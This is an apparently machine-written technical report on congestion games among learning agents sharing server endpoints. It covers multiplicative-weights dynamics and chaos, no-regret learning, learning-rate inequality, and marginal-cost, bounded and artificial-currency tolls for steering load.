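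### Multiplicative weights

Under multiplicative weights, an agent keeps a probability for each option and lowers it in proportion to how badly the option has performed. The exponential version of the rule is

$$p_e(t+1) = \frac{p_e(t)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{c_e(t)}}{\sum_f p_f(t)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{c_f(t)}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The agent has to know what every option would have cost, including those it did not choose. A linear version multiplies each probability by $1-\varepsilon c_e(t)$ instead of $(1-\varepsilon)^{c_e(t)}$, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

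*Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* (Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, 2009) showed that multiplicative weights with a small enough learning rate leads to pure equilibria in almost all congestion games with a finite number of agents. Reaching a pure equilibrium matters most when there are few agents. Two agents who each toss a coin between A and C wait 0.15 seconds on average, compared with 0.1 seconds if they use different endpoints. With 100 agents, the average is 5.05 seconds if they toss coins and 5 seconds if they split evenly.

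Palaiopanos and colleagues proved a more robust result for the linear version. In every congestion game, the expected potential falls each round until the probabilities stop changing. The learning rate $\varepsilon$ can be constant and differ between agents, provided $1-\varepsilon c$ stays positive for every cost $c$ the agent could face. If all the starting probabilities are positive and the rule's resting points are isolated, the agents end at a Nash equilibrium.

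The exponential rule has no such guarantee. In one example, two agents choose between two identical endpoints, and an agent incurs a loss of 1/2 if it is alone and 1 if it shares. The learning rate is $1 - e^{-10}$, or about 0.99995. If each agent starts with a 90% probability of using the first endpoint, then under the exponential rule that probability drops to 14%, rises to 86% and keeps alternating. The agents share an endpoint about three-quarters of the time. Under the linear rule, both agents' probabilities go to 50% in one step and stay there, so they share half the time.

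That is an equilibrium, but a worse one than each agent having its own endpoint. The agents can't separate because they started with identical probabilities and so always make identical changes. If they instead start at 90% and 80%, the linear rule takes them to 69% and 31%, then to 84% and 16%, and eventually to separate endpoints.

Palaiopanos and colleagues also analyse two endpoints with costs of load/4 and 1.4 × load/4, and a learning rate of $1-e^{-40}$. At equilibrium, each agent uses the first endpoint with probability 75%. Under the exponential rule, this probability can cycle from about 42% to almost 100%, then to 83% and back to 42%. A theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke implies that a rule of this kind with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points from which the agents never settle into any cycle. This is known as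 Li–Yorke chaos.

An agent's reaction depends on its learning rate multiplied by its cost, and costs rise with congestion, so oscillation may occur in practice even at learning rates less extreme than these.

### Small steps, large steps and growing demand

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study the exponential rule in a very large population. Return to endpoints A and C, and write $(1-\varepsilon)^c$ as $e^{-sc}$, where $s = \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$ is the step size. A step of 0.1 means that each extra second of delay reduces an option's weight by about 10%. If $x$ is the share of agents on A, the two delays are $10x$ and $10(1-x)$ seconds, and the rule becomes

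$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{x_t + (1-x_t)\exp\bigl(20s(x_t-0.5)\bigr)}.$$

Starting with 60 agents on A, this gives the following loads.

| Round | Load on A, step 0.1 | Load on A, step 0.3 | Load on A, step 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 55.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 52.6 | 52.4 | 81.3 |
| 3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 93.1 |
| 5 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 7.1 |
| Long run | 50 | 50 | 7 and 93, alternating |

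When the step $s$ is 0.3, the agents overshoot, but by less each time. When it is 0.6, each correction is at first larger than the last, until almost all the agents are moving together. The limit is $s = 0.4$, where $20s = 8$. Above it, almost every starting point leads to a cycle that repeats every two rounds.

With a step of 0.6, the average agent waits 8.7 seconds, because in every round 93 agents are on the crowded endpoint and 7 are on the fast one. Total delay averages 869 seconds instead of 500. An operator who looked only at the averages for each endpoint would think the system was working perfectly, because over many rounds the load on A still averages exactly 50 and the delay at each endpoint averages 5 seconds.

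Chotibut and colleagues prove that this gap between average load and average cost is general for two endpoints whose delays are proportional to load. From any starting point where both are in use, the average share on A converges to its equilibrium value $x^*$, even if the shares themselves are chaotic. Average social cost, divided by the lowest possible, is

$$1 + \frac{\text{variance of } x}{x^*(1-x^*)}.$$

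For equal endpoints, this ratio approaches 2, the worst value any pattern of choices could produce, as the step or the demand grows. The price of anarchy in the same game is 1 because the equilibrium is also the best arrangement.

Demand has the same effect as the step size. Let $D_A$ and $D_C$ be the delays that each endpoint would have if all the agents used it. The equilibrium is unstable when

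$$s\,(D_A + D_C) > \frac{2}{x^*(1-x^*)}.$$

With a step of 0.3, a group of 100 agents settles. If the number of agents doubles and capacity stays the same, all the delays double, and the shares follow the last column of the table instead of the middle one. Oscillation starts at about 133 agents. Increasing capacity in proportion to demand would prevent it, since the agents react to seconds of delay, not to the number of other agents.

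If agents split unequally between two routes at equilibrium, high demand leads to chaos. Chotibut and colleagues show this for a game in which 70% of agents use one route at equilibrium. As demand grows, the shares first alternate between two values, then cycle through four, and eventually never repeat. If we label each round only "roughly balanced", "first route too full" or "second route too full", the number of label sequences that can occur grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The long-run average cost can also depend on where the agents started.

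The loads don't oscillate in the original two-endpoint example, because A is faster than B unless every agent is on it. Agents who use multiplicative weights keep moving to A at any step size and end up at the inefficient equilibrium. A toll of 5 cents on A would make the even split an equilibrium, but the loads would then oscillate if the step size exceeded 0.8. An operator who improves the equilibrium may therefore make it harder for the agents to reach.

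### What "no regret" promises

An agent's regret is its average cost minus the average cost of the best single option in hindsight. In the oscillation above, an agent waited 8.7 seconds on average but would have waited 5 if it had stayed on A throughout, so its regret is 3.7 seconds. An agent using multiplicative weights becomes a no-regret learner if it suitably reduces its learning rate over time. With a constant learning rate, its regret may never disappear.

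Agents that use no-regret learning can keep moving. Suppose one agent alternates between endpoints A and C, and another does the same in the opposite order. Each is always alone and waits 0.1 seconds. If either had stayed on one endpoint, it would have shared it with the other agent half the time and waited 0.15 seconds on average, so neither has any regret.

No-regret learning generally leads the record of play towards a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a way of choosing everyone's actions at random, possibly in coordination, such that no agent would gain by committing to a single option beforehand. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, by Monnot and Piliouras, establishes a strong equivalence between no-regret learning and coarse correlated equilibria. Nash equilibria are a special case of these equilibria, so the operator learns less from knowing that agents have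 no regret than from knowing that they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

No-regret learning limits the damage, because the price-of-anarchy bounds for linear delays (5/2, or 4/3 in a very large population) also apply to the learners' long-run average delay. In Chotibut and colleagues' game with two linear endpoints, regret is proportional to the variance of the shares, so a population without regret can't keep oscillating significantly.

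But the long run can be very long. For multiplicative weights with a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the standard upper bound on average regret is

$$\frac{(M+1)\sqrt{\ln m}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible cost and $m$ the number of options. With 100 agents on A and C, $M$ is 10 seconds, and the bound falls below a tenth of a second after about 8,400 rounds. With 1,000 agents and the same capacity, $M$ is 100 seconds and it takes about 707,000 rounds. At one job a minute, that is 16 months instead of six days. The agents may do better than the bound, but the operator can't count on it.

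Growth in demand can also cancel the effect of a shrinking learning rate. Chotibut and colleagues show that if the learning rate in round $n$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the population grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, the system can stay chaotic forever. They also cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant called EXP3, which learns only from the options it tries, failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choice.

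### Who gains while agents learn

Average costs can also hide differences between agents. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated 200 commuters in two equal groups with different starting points and a common destination. The commuters used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the value of each route $a$ and updates it after each trip:

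$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\bigl[R + \delta \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is the negative of the travel time, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the weight on future trips. An agent usually takes the route with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time. Michailidis and colleagues kept the average learning rate at 0.2 and made one group learn up to five times as fast as the other.

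At a ratio of five to one, the learning rates are 0.33 and 0.07. Suppose a route's travel time falls from 10 minutes to 5 and the agents ignore future trips. A fast learner needs four trips on the route to bring its estimate within a minute of the true time, and a slow learner needs 24. By the time the slow learners have made those trips, the fast learners may have filled the route.

The first simulated network was a version of Braess's paradox in which a new link raises total travel time at equilibrium from 300 to 400. When both groups learned at the same rate, total travel time settled between those two figures, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When the rates differed, the faster-learning group had shorter trips, an advantage that lasted to the end of the 10,000 rounds. Total travel time was similar in both cases, so measuring it alone would not reveal the inequality.

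The other network was a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro. At equilibrium, each new line reduces both total travel time and the gap between commuters from the west and the east. Learning agents did not always achieve this. Michailidis and colleagues measure the agents' inefficiency by the "price of learning", the expected social cost at a given time divided by the lowest possible social cost. On the existing network this ratio eventually fell to 1, but it took thousands of rounds when the learning rates were very unequal. Even after it reached 1, western commuters had longer trips than at equilibrium if the eastern group learned faster. With a hypothetical extra line, some combinations of learning rates left the price of learning permanently above 1.

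An operator that adds a server might see something similar. Owners whose agents adapt quickly would benefit first, and might keep benefiting after the loads stop changing.

### What the operator has to assume

An operator can steer agents without knowing their learning rules, but it needs to know that their behavior settles. The pricing method of Maheshwari and colleagues works with many learning rules, but it changes prices slowly and assumes that agents would reach a unique equilibrium if prices stayed fixed. The operator can partly test this assumption by holding prices constant and watching the loads. It must record the loads every round, because hourly averages would look the same whether they were steady at 50 or alternating between 7 and 93.

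The operator can also use the loads to predict oscillation before it starts. In the run with a step of 0.3, the load on A was above its final value by 10, then below it by 4.8, above it by 2.4 and below it by 1.2. Each deviation is about −0.5 times the one before. For multiplicative weights on these two endpoints, this ratio is $1-5s$ at 100 agents and falls linearly as demand grows. The loads stop settling when the ratio reaches −1, so the operator could calculate that there is room for a third more agents. In the run with a step of 0.1, the ratio is about +0.5, and demand could quadruple before reaching that limit. Other learning rules give different formulas, but whenever agents react smoothly to the previous round's loads alone, a ratio approaching −1 indicates that the loads may soon stop settling.

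Steady loads don't show whether each agent is using the endpoint it prefers. Suppose the operator of the original two endpoints sees 84 agents on A and 16 on B. The agents might all be making logit choices with a noise of 1 cent, or 16 of them might have a private value of 5 cents for B. A toll of 1 cent on A would distinguish the two cases. The load on A would fall to about 78 in the first case and stay at 84 in the second.

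But private values can also vary across a large population so that they produce exactly the same loads as logit choice at every toll. An operator who sees only loads could not then distinguish noise from preference by varying prices. The difference matters for social cost because being on B is a mistake only for the noisy agents. An operator who can follow individual accounts has a better chance, because noisy agents keep switching between endpoints while agents with fixed preferences stay where they are.

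## Tolls computed from load alone

An operator that sees only loads can't work out what each agent wants, but it can still lead the agents to the arrangement with the lowest social cost by charging each one for the delay it causes the others. To do this, the operator must know the delay functions, and all the agents must put the same money value on a second of waiting.

### The marginal-cost toll

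With $n_e$ agents on endpoint $e$, the presence of any one of them raises the wait of the other $n_e-1$ from $d_e(n_e-1)$ to $d_e(n_e)$. If a second is worth 1 cent to everyone, the externality in cents is

$$\tau_e(n_e) = (n_e-1)\,\bigl(d_e(n_e)-d_e(n_e-1)\bigr).$$

Economists call this charge the marginal-cost toll. On endpoint A of the two-endpoint example, each user adds 0.1 seconds to everyone else's wait, so the toll is $(n-1)/10$ cents when the load is $n$. The delay on B never changes, so B's toll is zero.

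The fiftieth agent to join A waits 5 seconds and pays 4.9 cents. Its total cost of 9.9 cents is slightly better than waiting 10 seconds on B. The fifty-first would wait 5.1 seconds and pay 5 cents, which is slightly worse than B. Fifty agents therefore settle on A, and total delay is 750 seconds instead of about 1,000.

The same thing happens with other delay functions. Add the toll to each term of Rosenthal's potential, and the charge for the $k$-th user becomes

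$$d_e(k)+(k-1)\bigl(d_e(k)-d_e(k-1)\bigr) = k\,d_e(k)-(k-1)\,d_e(k-1).$$

The right-hand side is the rise in the endpoint's total delay when its load goes from $k-1$ to $k$. Adding up these rises from the first user to the last gives $n_e\,d_e(n_e)$, the endpoint's total delay. The potential of the tolled game is therefore the total delay across all endpoints. Without a toll, the fifty-first agent's move to A lowers the potential by 4.9 and raises total delay by 0.1. With the toll, the move would raise both by 0.1, so the agent stays on B.

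### Why the operator doesn't need the private values

Now the 100 agents have hidden private values for A of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 10 cents, where one cent is worth one second. The operator doesn't know about these values and keeps using the same rule.

| Toll on A (cents) | Agents on A | Social cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 495 |
| Fixed at 5 | 75 | 340 |
| $(n-1)/10$ | 67 | 330 |

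Private values count as negative costs, so these totals are lower than the earlier ones. The lowest possible social cost is 330 cents, reached when the 67 agents who value A most use A. The last of them has a load cost of 6.7 cents, a toll of 6.6 cents and a private value of 3.4 cents, so its net cost on A is 6.7 + 6.6 − 3.4 = 9.9 cents. The next agent would face 6.8 + 6.7 − 3.3 = 10.2 cents, so it prefers B. With a fixed toll of 5 cents, which was correct without private values, eight too many agents choose A.

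An agent's private value affects only its own cost, and the agent already takes it into account. What it ignores is the delay it causes others, and that depends only on the load and the delay function. The toll adds exactly this missing part. In the notation of the earlier sections, the potential becomes

$$\Phi = \sum_e n_e\,d_e(n_e) - \sum_i v_i(e_i),$$

which is the social cost. The operator can't calculate it, but every move that benefits an agent lowers it.

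A fixed toll of 6.6 cents would also put 67 agents on A, but the operator would have to know the private values to calculate it. With a toll that follows the load, the operator can find that figure by waiting for the agents to settle.

The rule assumes that the operator knows the delay functions, and the next section drops that assumption. It also assumes that each agent has a different owner, since an owner with many jobs on A already bears some of the delay those jobs cause.

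### Sandholm's price schemes

In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002), William Sandholm proved that such tolls work for large populations that learn in many different ways. His planner knows how the delay on each street depends on its traffic but not how much each commuter values getting to work. The planner can count the cars on a street but can't tell who is driving them. It charges the marginal-cost toll for the current traffic on each street, so it can set each toll without knowing the rest of the network or anyone's full route.

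Commuters in this model can stay at home, and they differ in how much they value the trip, but they choose between routes only by delay and price. *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) lets each agent have a separate private value for every option, as the agents in this report do. These values can take any form as long as they don't depend on what others choose.

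The planner also doesn't need to know the agents' learning rules, as long as they are well-behaved, meaning that agents on the whole move towards better options and stop only at an equilibrium. Imitation doesn't qualify, because agents can't copy the users of an endpoint that has no users. But the 2002 paper shows that imitating agents reach the same result if every route has some users at the start.

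Under these conditions the efficient pattern is the only equilibrium, and the agents approach it from any starting point. This is stronger than the traditional result for taxes on externalities. A toll fixed at its ideal level makes the efficient pattern an equilibrium, but some games have other equilibria that the agents may reach instead.

The proof requires total delay to curve upwards as load rises, so that the potential has only one low point. The 2002 paper states this as the condition $u\,c''(u) > -2\,c'(u)$ on each street, where $c(u)$ is the delay at load $u$. Any delay curve that rises in a straight line or gets steeper meets this condition. Curves that flatten also meet it, unless they flatten very sharply.

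The 2004 paper also covers games that have no potential before the operator intervenes. If commuters choose when to leave, early drivers can delay later ones without being delayed by them, and the same is true of jobs in a queue. The toll for an early slot must therefore include the delay passed on to later slots, which the operator can calculate from the load at each time. Once the operator charges these tolls, the game has a potential equal to the agents' total payoff.

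After the agents settle, the operator can freeze the tolls. Sandholm proves in the 2002 paper that the agents will then return to the efficient pattern after any disturbance to their behaviour. In the example with private values, the frozen toll would be 6.6 cents, which stays right only while those values stay the same.

Freezing the toll can also prevent oscillation. Sandholm's main theorems assume that loads change continuously, but many agents may revise their choices at once. A toll that rises with load makes the cost of A rise twice as fast as delay alone would, so agents react more strongly to each change. For agents without private values who use multiplicative weights, the largest step size at which the loads settle is then 0.4, half the 0.8 given earlier for a fixed toll of 5 cents.

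### When more users make an endpoint faster

Some resources get faster as more agents use them, up to a point. For example, a server that processes requests in batches might hold each request until enough similar ones arrive. Suppose ten agents choose between two such servers, P and Q. With $n$ users, the wait is $12-n$ seconds on P and $11-n$ seconds on Q. Each user shortens the wait for the others on the same server, so the marginal-cost toll is negative and the operator pays every user $n-1$ cents.

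The best arrangement puts all ten agents on Q, for a total delay of 10 seconds. If they all start on P, the total delay is 20 seconds. But an agent that moved to Q alone would wait 10 seconds instead of 2 and lose a 9-cent payment. Both arrangements are equilibria, and the toll doesn't move the agents from the worse one to the better one.

In *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, Sandholm (2005) solves this problem by assuming that agents sometimes make mistakes. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its choice using the logit rule. In the long run, agents favour patterns with a low potential, and the toll makes the potential equal to social cost. If the noise in their choices is small enough, the agents spend almost all their time in the pattern with the lowest social cost. The theorem holds for any private values and any starting point, whether agents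 help or harm one another.

This prediction can take extremely long to come true. On the way from P to Q, the ten agents have to pass through patterns with total delays of up to 65 seconds. With a noise of 1 cent, they would need about $10^{18}$ decisions on average before all were on Q. With a noise of 5 cents, they would need only about 900, but would then all be on Q only about two-thirds of the time. Sandholm acknowledges that these waits can grow exponentially with the number of agents, though they may be much shorter when agents interact mostly with a few neighbours. The operator in this example would do better to close P for a while.

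### Asking the agents instead

An operator could also ask the agents for their private values. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each agent reports what every option is worth to it, and the operator calculates the best assignment from the reports. The operator bases each agent's payment on how its report affects the others, so that no agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

The operator then has to collect all the reports and make sure that every agent follows its assignment. Sandholm's 2005 paper shows why the second task is difficult if the operator can't tell agents apart. Ten identical agents choose between two options, and the best arrangement puts five on each. All ten face the same prices, so if one option were best for an agent regardless of what the others did, it would be best for all ten, and they would all take it. The operator therefore can't use prices to make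 each agent's assigned option its best choice regardless of what the others do.

Sandholm concludes that reports suit an operator who can gather them easily and place the agents itself, and that tolls suit an operator whose many agents return repeatedly. An operator of model servers may be able to place jobs itself, but only if every job comes through an account it can identify.

### What load does not reveal

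All these results assume that a second of waiting costs every agent the same amount of money. If delay weights differ, the operator can't calculate the externality from load alone. Suppose 50 agents are on A and one more joins, adding 0.1 seconds to each wait. The newcomer costs the 50 a total of 5 cents if their delay weight is 1 cent per second and 15 cents if it is 3 cents per second, but the operator sees a load of 51 in both cases.

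An agent's weight also determines how strongly it responds to a toll. If all 100 agents had a weight of 3 and the operator kept charging $(n-1)/10$ cents, 75 of them would use A instead of 50, and total delay would be 812.5 seconds.

Knowing the average weight isn't enough to set the right toll. Suppose 80 agents have a weight of 3 and 20 have a weight of 1, for an average of 2.6. The agents with a weight of 1 are more patient and go to B, so everyone on A has a weight of 3. A marginal-cost toll based on the average is therefore too low and leaves 54 agents on A, four more than in the best arrangement.

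*Evolutionary Implementation in Aggregative Games* (Lahkar and Mukherjee, 2020) extends Sandholm's approach to agents whose payoffs don't split into a shared part and a private part, as happens when agents weigh delay differently. As in Sandholm's approach, the toll is the externality at the current pattern of choices, and it makes the potential equal to the agents' total payoff. But to calculate this toll directly, the operator has to know which kinds of agent are using each option. Lahkar and Mukherjee argue that the operator could estimate the current externality with established empirical methods, which is still easier than predicting the efficient pattern in advance.

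### Tolls for known delay weights

Most research on differing weights aims to minimise total delay in seconds, counting each second equally for patient and hurried agents. With 50 agents on A, one more user adds 5 seconds to the others' total delay. To make every agent count those 5 seconds as its own delay, the operator would have to charge 5 cents to an agent with a weight of 1 and 15 cents to one with a weight of 3. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) rejects such pricing as unrealistic because users of the same road would pay different amounts.

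One price per resource can be enough. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden proved in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (2003) that if all traffic has the same starting point and destination, fixed tolls can make the traffic pattern with the least total delay an equilibrium, even when users value time very differently.

In the two-endpoint example, the operator wants 50 agents on A, where the wait is about 5 seconds shorter than on B. Each agent will pay up to 5 times its delay weight for a place on A, so the operator needs a toll that exactly 50 agents will pay. If half the agents have a weight of 3 and half a weight of 1, any toll between 5 and 15 cents works. If the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, the toll should be about 25 cents. The toll also gives the places on A to the agents who lose most by waiting, although the operator set it only to get 50 agents there.

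The operator needs to know how weights are distributed in the population, but not which agent has which weight. In larger networks, the operator can calculate the tolls by linear programming. In 2004, Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, and separately Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, extended the result to traffic with many starting points and destinations. Brown and Marden note in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games* (2015) that these calculations require an exact description of the network, the demand and the users' sensitivity to tolls. They also cite a proof that no fixed tolls can guarantee the best traffic pattern when those sensitivities are unknown.

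### Tolls for unknown delay weights

Suppose the operator knows only that every agent has the same delay weight, somewhere between $w_L$ and $w_U$ cents per second. Brown and Marden, in *Social Coordination in Unknown Price-Sensitive Populations* (2013), find the best multiple of the marginal-cost toll for this situation. They assume that delays rise in a straight line with load and that every route has some traffic even without tolls. The operator should charge as if the weight were $\sqrt{w_L w_U}$, and total delay will then exceed the minimum by a factor of at most

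$$\frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{1+\sqrt{q}+q}{(1+\sqrt{q})^2}, \qquad q = \frac{w_L}{w_U}.$$

If the weight is between 1 and 9 cents, the operator should set the toll as if the weight were 3. This toll is too high if the true weight is 1, so only 25 agents use A, and too low if it is 9, so 75 do. Total delay is 812.5 seconds in both cases, 8.3% above the minimum. For a tenfold range, the formula gives an excess of 9.0%. Brown and Marden print 8.3%, which is the figure for a ninefold range.

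Brown and Marden's later paper lets weights also differ between agents, and asks whether tolls can bring total delay as close to the minimum as the operator likes. They can if the tolls are high enough. The "universal" toll on an endpoint with load $f$ and delay $\ell(f)$ is

$$\tau(f) = \kappa\,\bigl(\ell(f) + f\,\ell'(f)\bigr).$$

The part in brackets is the endpoint's own delay plus the delay that another user would cause others. When the multiplier $\kappa$ is very large, agents choose almost entirely by toll. Everyone ranks the tolls in the same order, whatever their delay weights, and the tolls alone produce the pattern of use with the least total delay. This works on any network whose delay curves never bend downwards, provided every agent is at least slightly averse to paying.

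If the operator has to keep tolls below some limit, it can do better with a different rule. Brown and Marden derive the best one for parallel endpoints, where each agent uses a single endpoint, when delay is a straight line $af+b$ and every endpoint has users without tolls. The operator charges $\kappa_1$ times the part of the delay that grows with load and $\kappa_2$ times the constant part:

$$\tau(f) = \kappa_1 af + \kappa_2 b, \qquad \kappa_2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\kappa_1^2-w_Lw_U}{w_L+w_U+2\kappa_1}\right\}.$$

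It should make $\kappa_1$ as large as the limit allows. When $\kappa_1$ is at least $\sqrt{w_Lw_U}$, total delay exceeds the minimum by a factor of at most

$$\frac{4}{3}\left(1-\frac{(1+k)(q+k)}{(1+2k+q)^2}\right), \qquad k=\frac{\kappa_1}{w_U}.$$

The table below applies these rules to the two endpoints when delay weights are between 1 and 9 cents per second, treating the population as continuous. The last column gives the worst total delay when every agent has the same weight. Mixing weights within the range doesn't make it worse.

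| Rule | Toll on A at load $n$ (cents) | Toll on B (cents) | Load on A if all weights are 1 | Load on A if all weights are 9 | Worst total delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled marginal-cost toll | $0.3n$ | 0 | 25 | 75 | 812.5 |
| Universal, $\kappa = 5$ | $n$ | 50 | 55 | 74 | 806 |
| Best bounded, $\kappa_1 = 10$ | $n$ | 30.3 | 37 | 63 | 768 |
| Universal, $\kappa = 100$ | $20n$ | 1,000 | 50 | 52 | 750.5 |

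The two rules in the middle rows charge the same on A. The universal toll charges too much on B, so too many agents use A whatever their weight. The best bounded toll charges less on B, so the load on A is too low by 13 at one extreme of the weight and too high by 13 at the other, and the worst case is much better than under the universal toll.

The universal toll in the last row gets within 0.1% of the minimum, but it charges about 10 dollars per job to agents who would pay at most 90 cents to avoid the whole wait. If every job has to go to one of the two endpoints, only the difference between the tolls matters, so the operator could subtract 10 dollars from both. Endpoint A would then be free at a load of 50 and cost 20 cents more for each extra user. But a toll this steep would still make agents overreact. If every agent has a weight of 1 and uses multiplicative weights, the loads settle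 only at step sizes below about 0.004.

Very high tolls also reduce the influence of private values on agents' choices. In the earlier example, where agents' private values for A range from 0.1 to 10 cents, 50 agents choose A under the universal toll with $\kappa = 100$, because private values of a few cents hardly affect a choice between tolls of about 10 dollars. Social cost is about 373 cents, compared with 330 under the marginal-cost toll and 340 under the fixed toll of 5 cents. Brown and Marden's guarantees concern only delay, so an operator shouldn't rely on them if they suspect that agents have other reasons to choose an endpoint.

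### When a toll makes matters worse

A toll based on the wrong delay weight can be worse than no toll. Suppose the operator believes that these agents have a delay weight of 9 when it is 1, and charges $9(n-1)/10$ cents on A. Only 19 agents use A, and social cost rises to 673 cents, from 495 without a toll. If the agents had no private values, the same toll would still help a little, putting ten agents on A and reducing total delay from about 1,000 seconds to 910.

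When agents choose routes through a network, a toll can increase total delay even if nobody has private values. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) considers tolls that depend only on each link's own delay function and traffic, for users whose sensitivities are mixed and unknown. If the networks can be complex enough and the users varied enough, any such rule that improves one network must make another worse. This is consistent with the result on universal tolls, which minimize total delay only in the limit. At any finite level, they may slightly worsen a network that was already efficient.

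When each agent needs only one of several parallel servers, the operator can choose a toll rule that never increases total delay. The operator is therefore safer using tolls in this setting than when agents need a chain of services.

### Rich owners and poor owners

An agent's delay weight reflects its owner's budget as well as the urgency of the job. A wealthy company may pay 3 cents to save a second on a routine task, while a student won't pay even 1 cent to save a second on work due that night. A toll gives the faster endpoint to the company every time. Measuring social cost in money has the same bias, so an arrangement that is efficient by that measure can still leave the more urgent job waiting. *Fair Artificial Currency Incentives in Repeated Weighted Congestion Games* (Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues, 2024) therefore objects that money tolls discriminate against people with lower incomes.

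The operator can reduce the harm by giving the money back. In the earlier case of 50 hurried agents (weight 3) and 50 patient ones (weight 1) with a toll of 10 cents on A, dividing the revenue equally gives each agent 5 cents. Each agent on A then has a cost of 15 + 10 − 5 = 20 cents, compared with 30 when all 100 agents use A. Each agent on B has a cost of 10 − 5 = 5 cents, compared with 10. Everyone is better off, although the agents with less to spend receive money rather than speed. When there are many agents, equal refunds hardly affect their choices, as Sandholm notes in the 2004 paper. But the refunds would encourage owners to register more agents.

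Another option is to accept slightly more total delay to make waits more equal. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* measures unfairness as the longest travel time divided by the shortest among people making the same trip, and studies compromises between the untolled equilibrium and the most efficient pattern. In the two-endpoint example, the even split makes some agents wait twice as long as others. Putting 67 agents on A lowers the ratio to about 1.5 but raises total delay from 750 seconds to 779.

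Pedroso and colleagues replace money with an artificial currency that nobody can buy or trade. An agent earns credits by using the slower endpoint and spends them on the faster one, so even a rich owner has to take turns. To keep half the agents on A, the operator charges one credit there and pays one credit on B. Over many rounds, every agent uses each endpoint half the time and waits 7.5 seconds on average. Each agent chooses when to use A, so it can save its credits for urgent jobs. If two-thirds of the agents should be on A, a job there costs one credit and a job on B earns two.

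Pedroso and colleagues study two resources shared by a very large population of agents whose urgency varies randomly from round to round. They prove that suitable prices bring the cost to society as close to the minimum as the operator likes, while the differences between agents' average delays disappear. The proof requires a suitable initial distribution of credits, but their simulations converged from every starting distribution they tried.

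If jobs differ in size, the operator also has to decide what fairness means. One set of prices for everyone gives large and small users the same average delay. To make delay proportional to job size, the operator needs different prices for different sizes, and even then it may not fully succeed.

Unlike the marginal-cost toll, these schemes can't work from loads alone. The operator has to keep an account for every agent, and it has to know the best split in advance because the ratio of the two prices determines how many agents use each endpoint. The agents also have to come back often enough to use their credits.

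Private values that stay the same over time cause another problem. If the agents with private values from 0.1 to 10 cents took equal turns on A, half of them at a time, social cost would average 497.5 cents, slightly more than with no scheme. The best prices would put about 75 agents on A at any time and lower the average to 434 cents, compared with 330 under the toll. Equal turns keep rich agents from buying a permanent place on the faster endpoint, but an agent that really needs A can't use it more often than the rest.

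## Finding the right prices by trial

To charge the marginal-cost toll, an operator must know how much one more job slows each endpoint at any load. It may not know this if its servers are new or its customers keep sending different kinds of jobs. But it can set a price, see how many agents come, and adjust the price.

### Raising the price when load exceeds capacity

Suppose the operator wants no more than $c_e$ agents on endpoint $e$. After each round, it updates the toll by

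$$\tau_e \leftarrow \max\bigl\{0,\ \tau_e + \gamma\,(n_e - c_e)\bigr\}.$$

The toll rises when the load is above the limit and falls when it is below. The step size $\gamma$ is the number of cents the toll changes for each agent above or below the limit. Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan analysed such rules for data networks in 1998, and the blockchain Ethereum sets its base fee similarly.

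In the two-endpoint example, let the limit on A be 50. If the agents settle after every price change, a toll of $\tau$ cents leaves $100-10\tau$ of them on A.

| Price changes so far | Toll and load, step 0.05 | Toll and load, step 0.15 | Toll and load, step 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 |
| 1 | 2.50 and 75 | 7.50 and 25 | 10 and 0 |
| 2 | 3.75 and 62.5 | 3.75 and 62.5 | 0 and 100 |
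| 3 | 4.38 and 56.3 | 5.63 and 43.8 | 10 and 0 |
| 4 | 4.69 and 53.1 | 4.69 and 53.1 | 0 and 100 |

Both smaller steps lead to the right toll of 5 cents, while a step of 0.2 never does. The limit on the step size depends on how many agents leave for each cent of toll. The operator doesn't know this number at the start but can estimate it from a small first change in the toll. In the second column, 25 agents left at a toll of 2.5 cents, so ten leave for each cent, and any step below 2/10 will converge.

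To see why the rule works, suppose each endpoint's delay $d_e$ is constant as long as the load stays within the limit. The operator wants the lowest social cost that respects all the limits. Consider this function of the tolls:

$$g(\tau) = \sum_i \min_e \bigl\{ w_i d_e + \tau_e - v_i(e) \bigr\} - \sum_e \tau_e c_e.$$

The first sum is the agents' total cost, including tolls, when each takes its cheapest option. The second is the revenue the operator would collect if every endpoint were exactly full. In any arrangement within the limits, the agents' total cost is at least the first sum and the revenue is at most the second, so the social cost is at least $g(\tau)$. The dual problem is to find the tolls that maximize this lower bound. Economists call these tolls shadow prices, because each one measures how much social cost would fall if its endpoint had room for one more agent.

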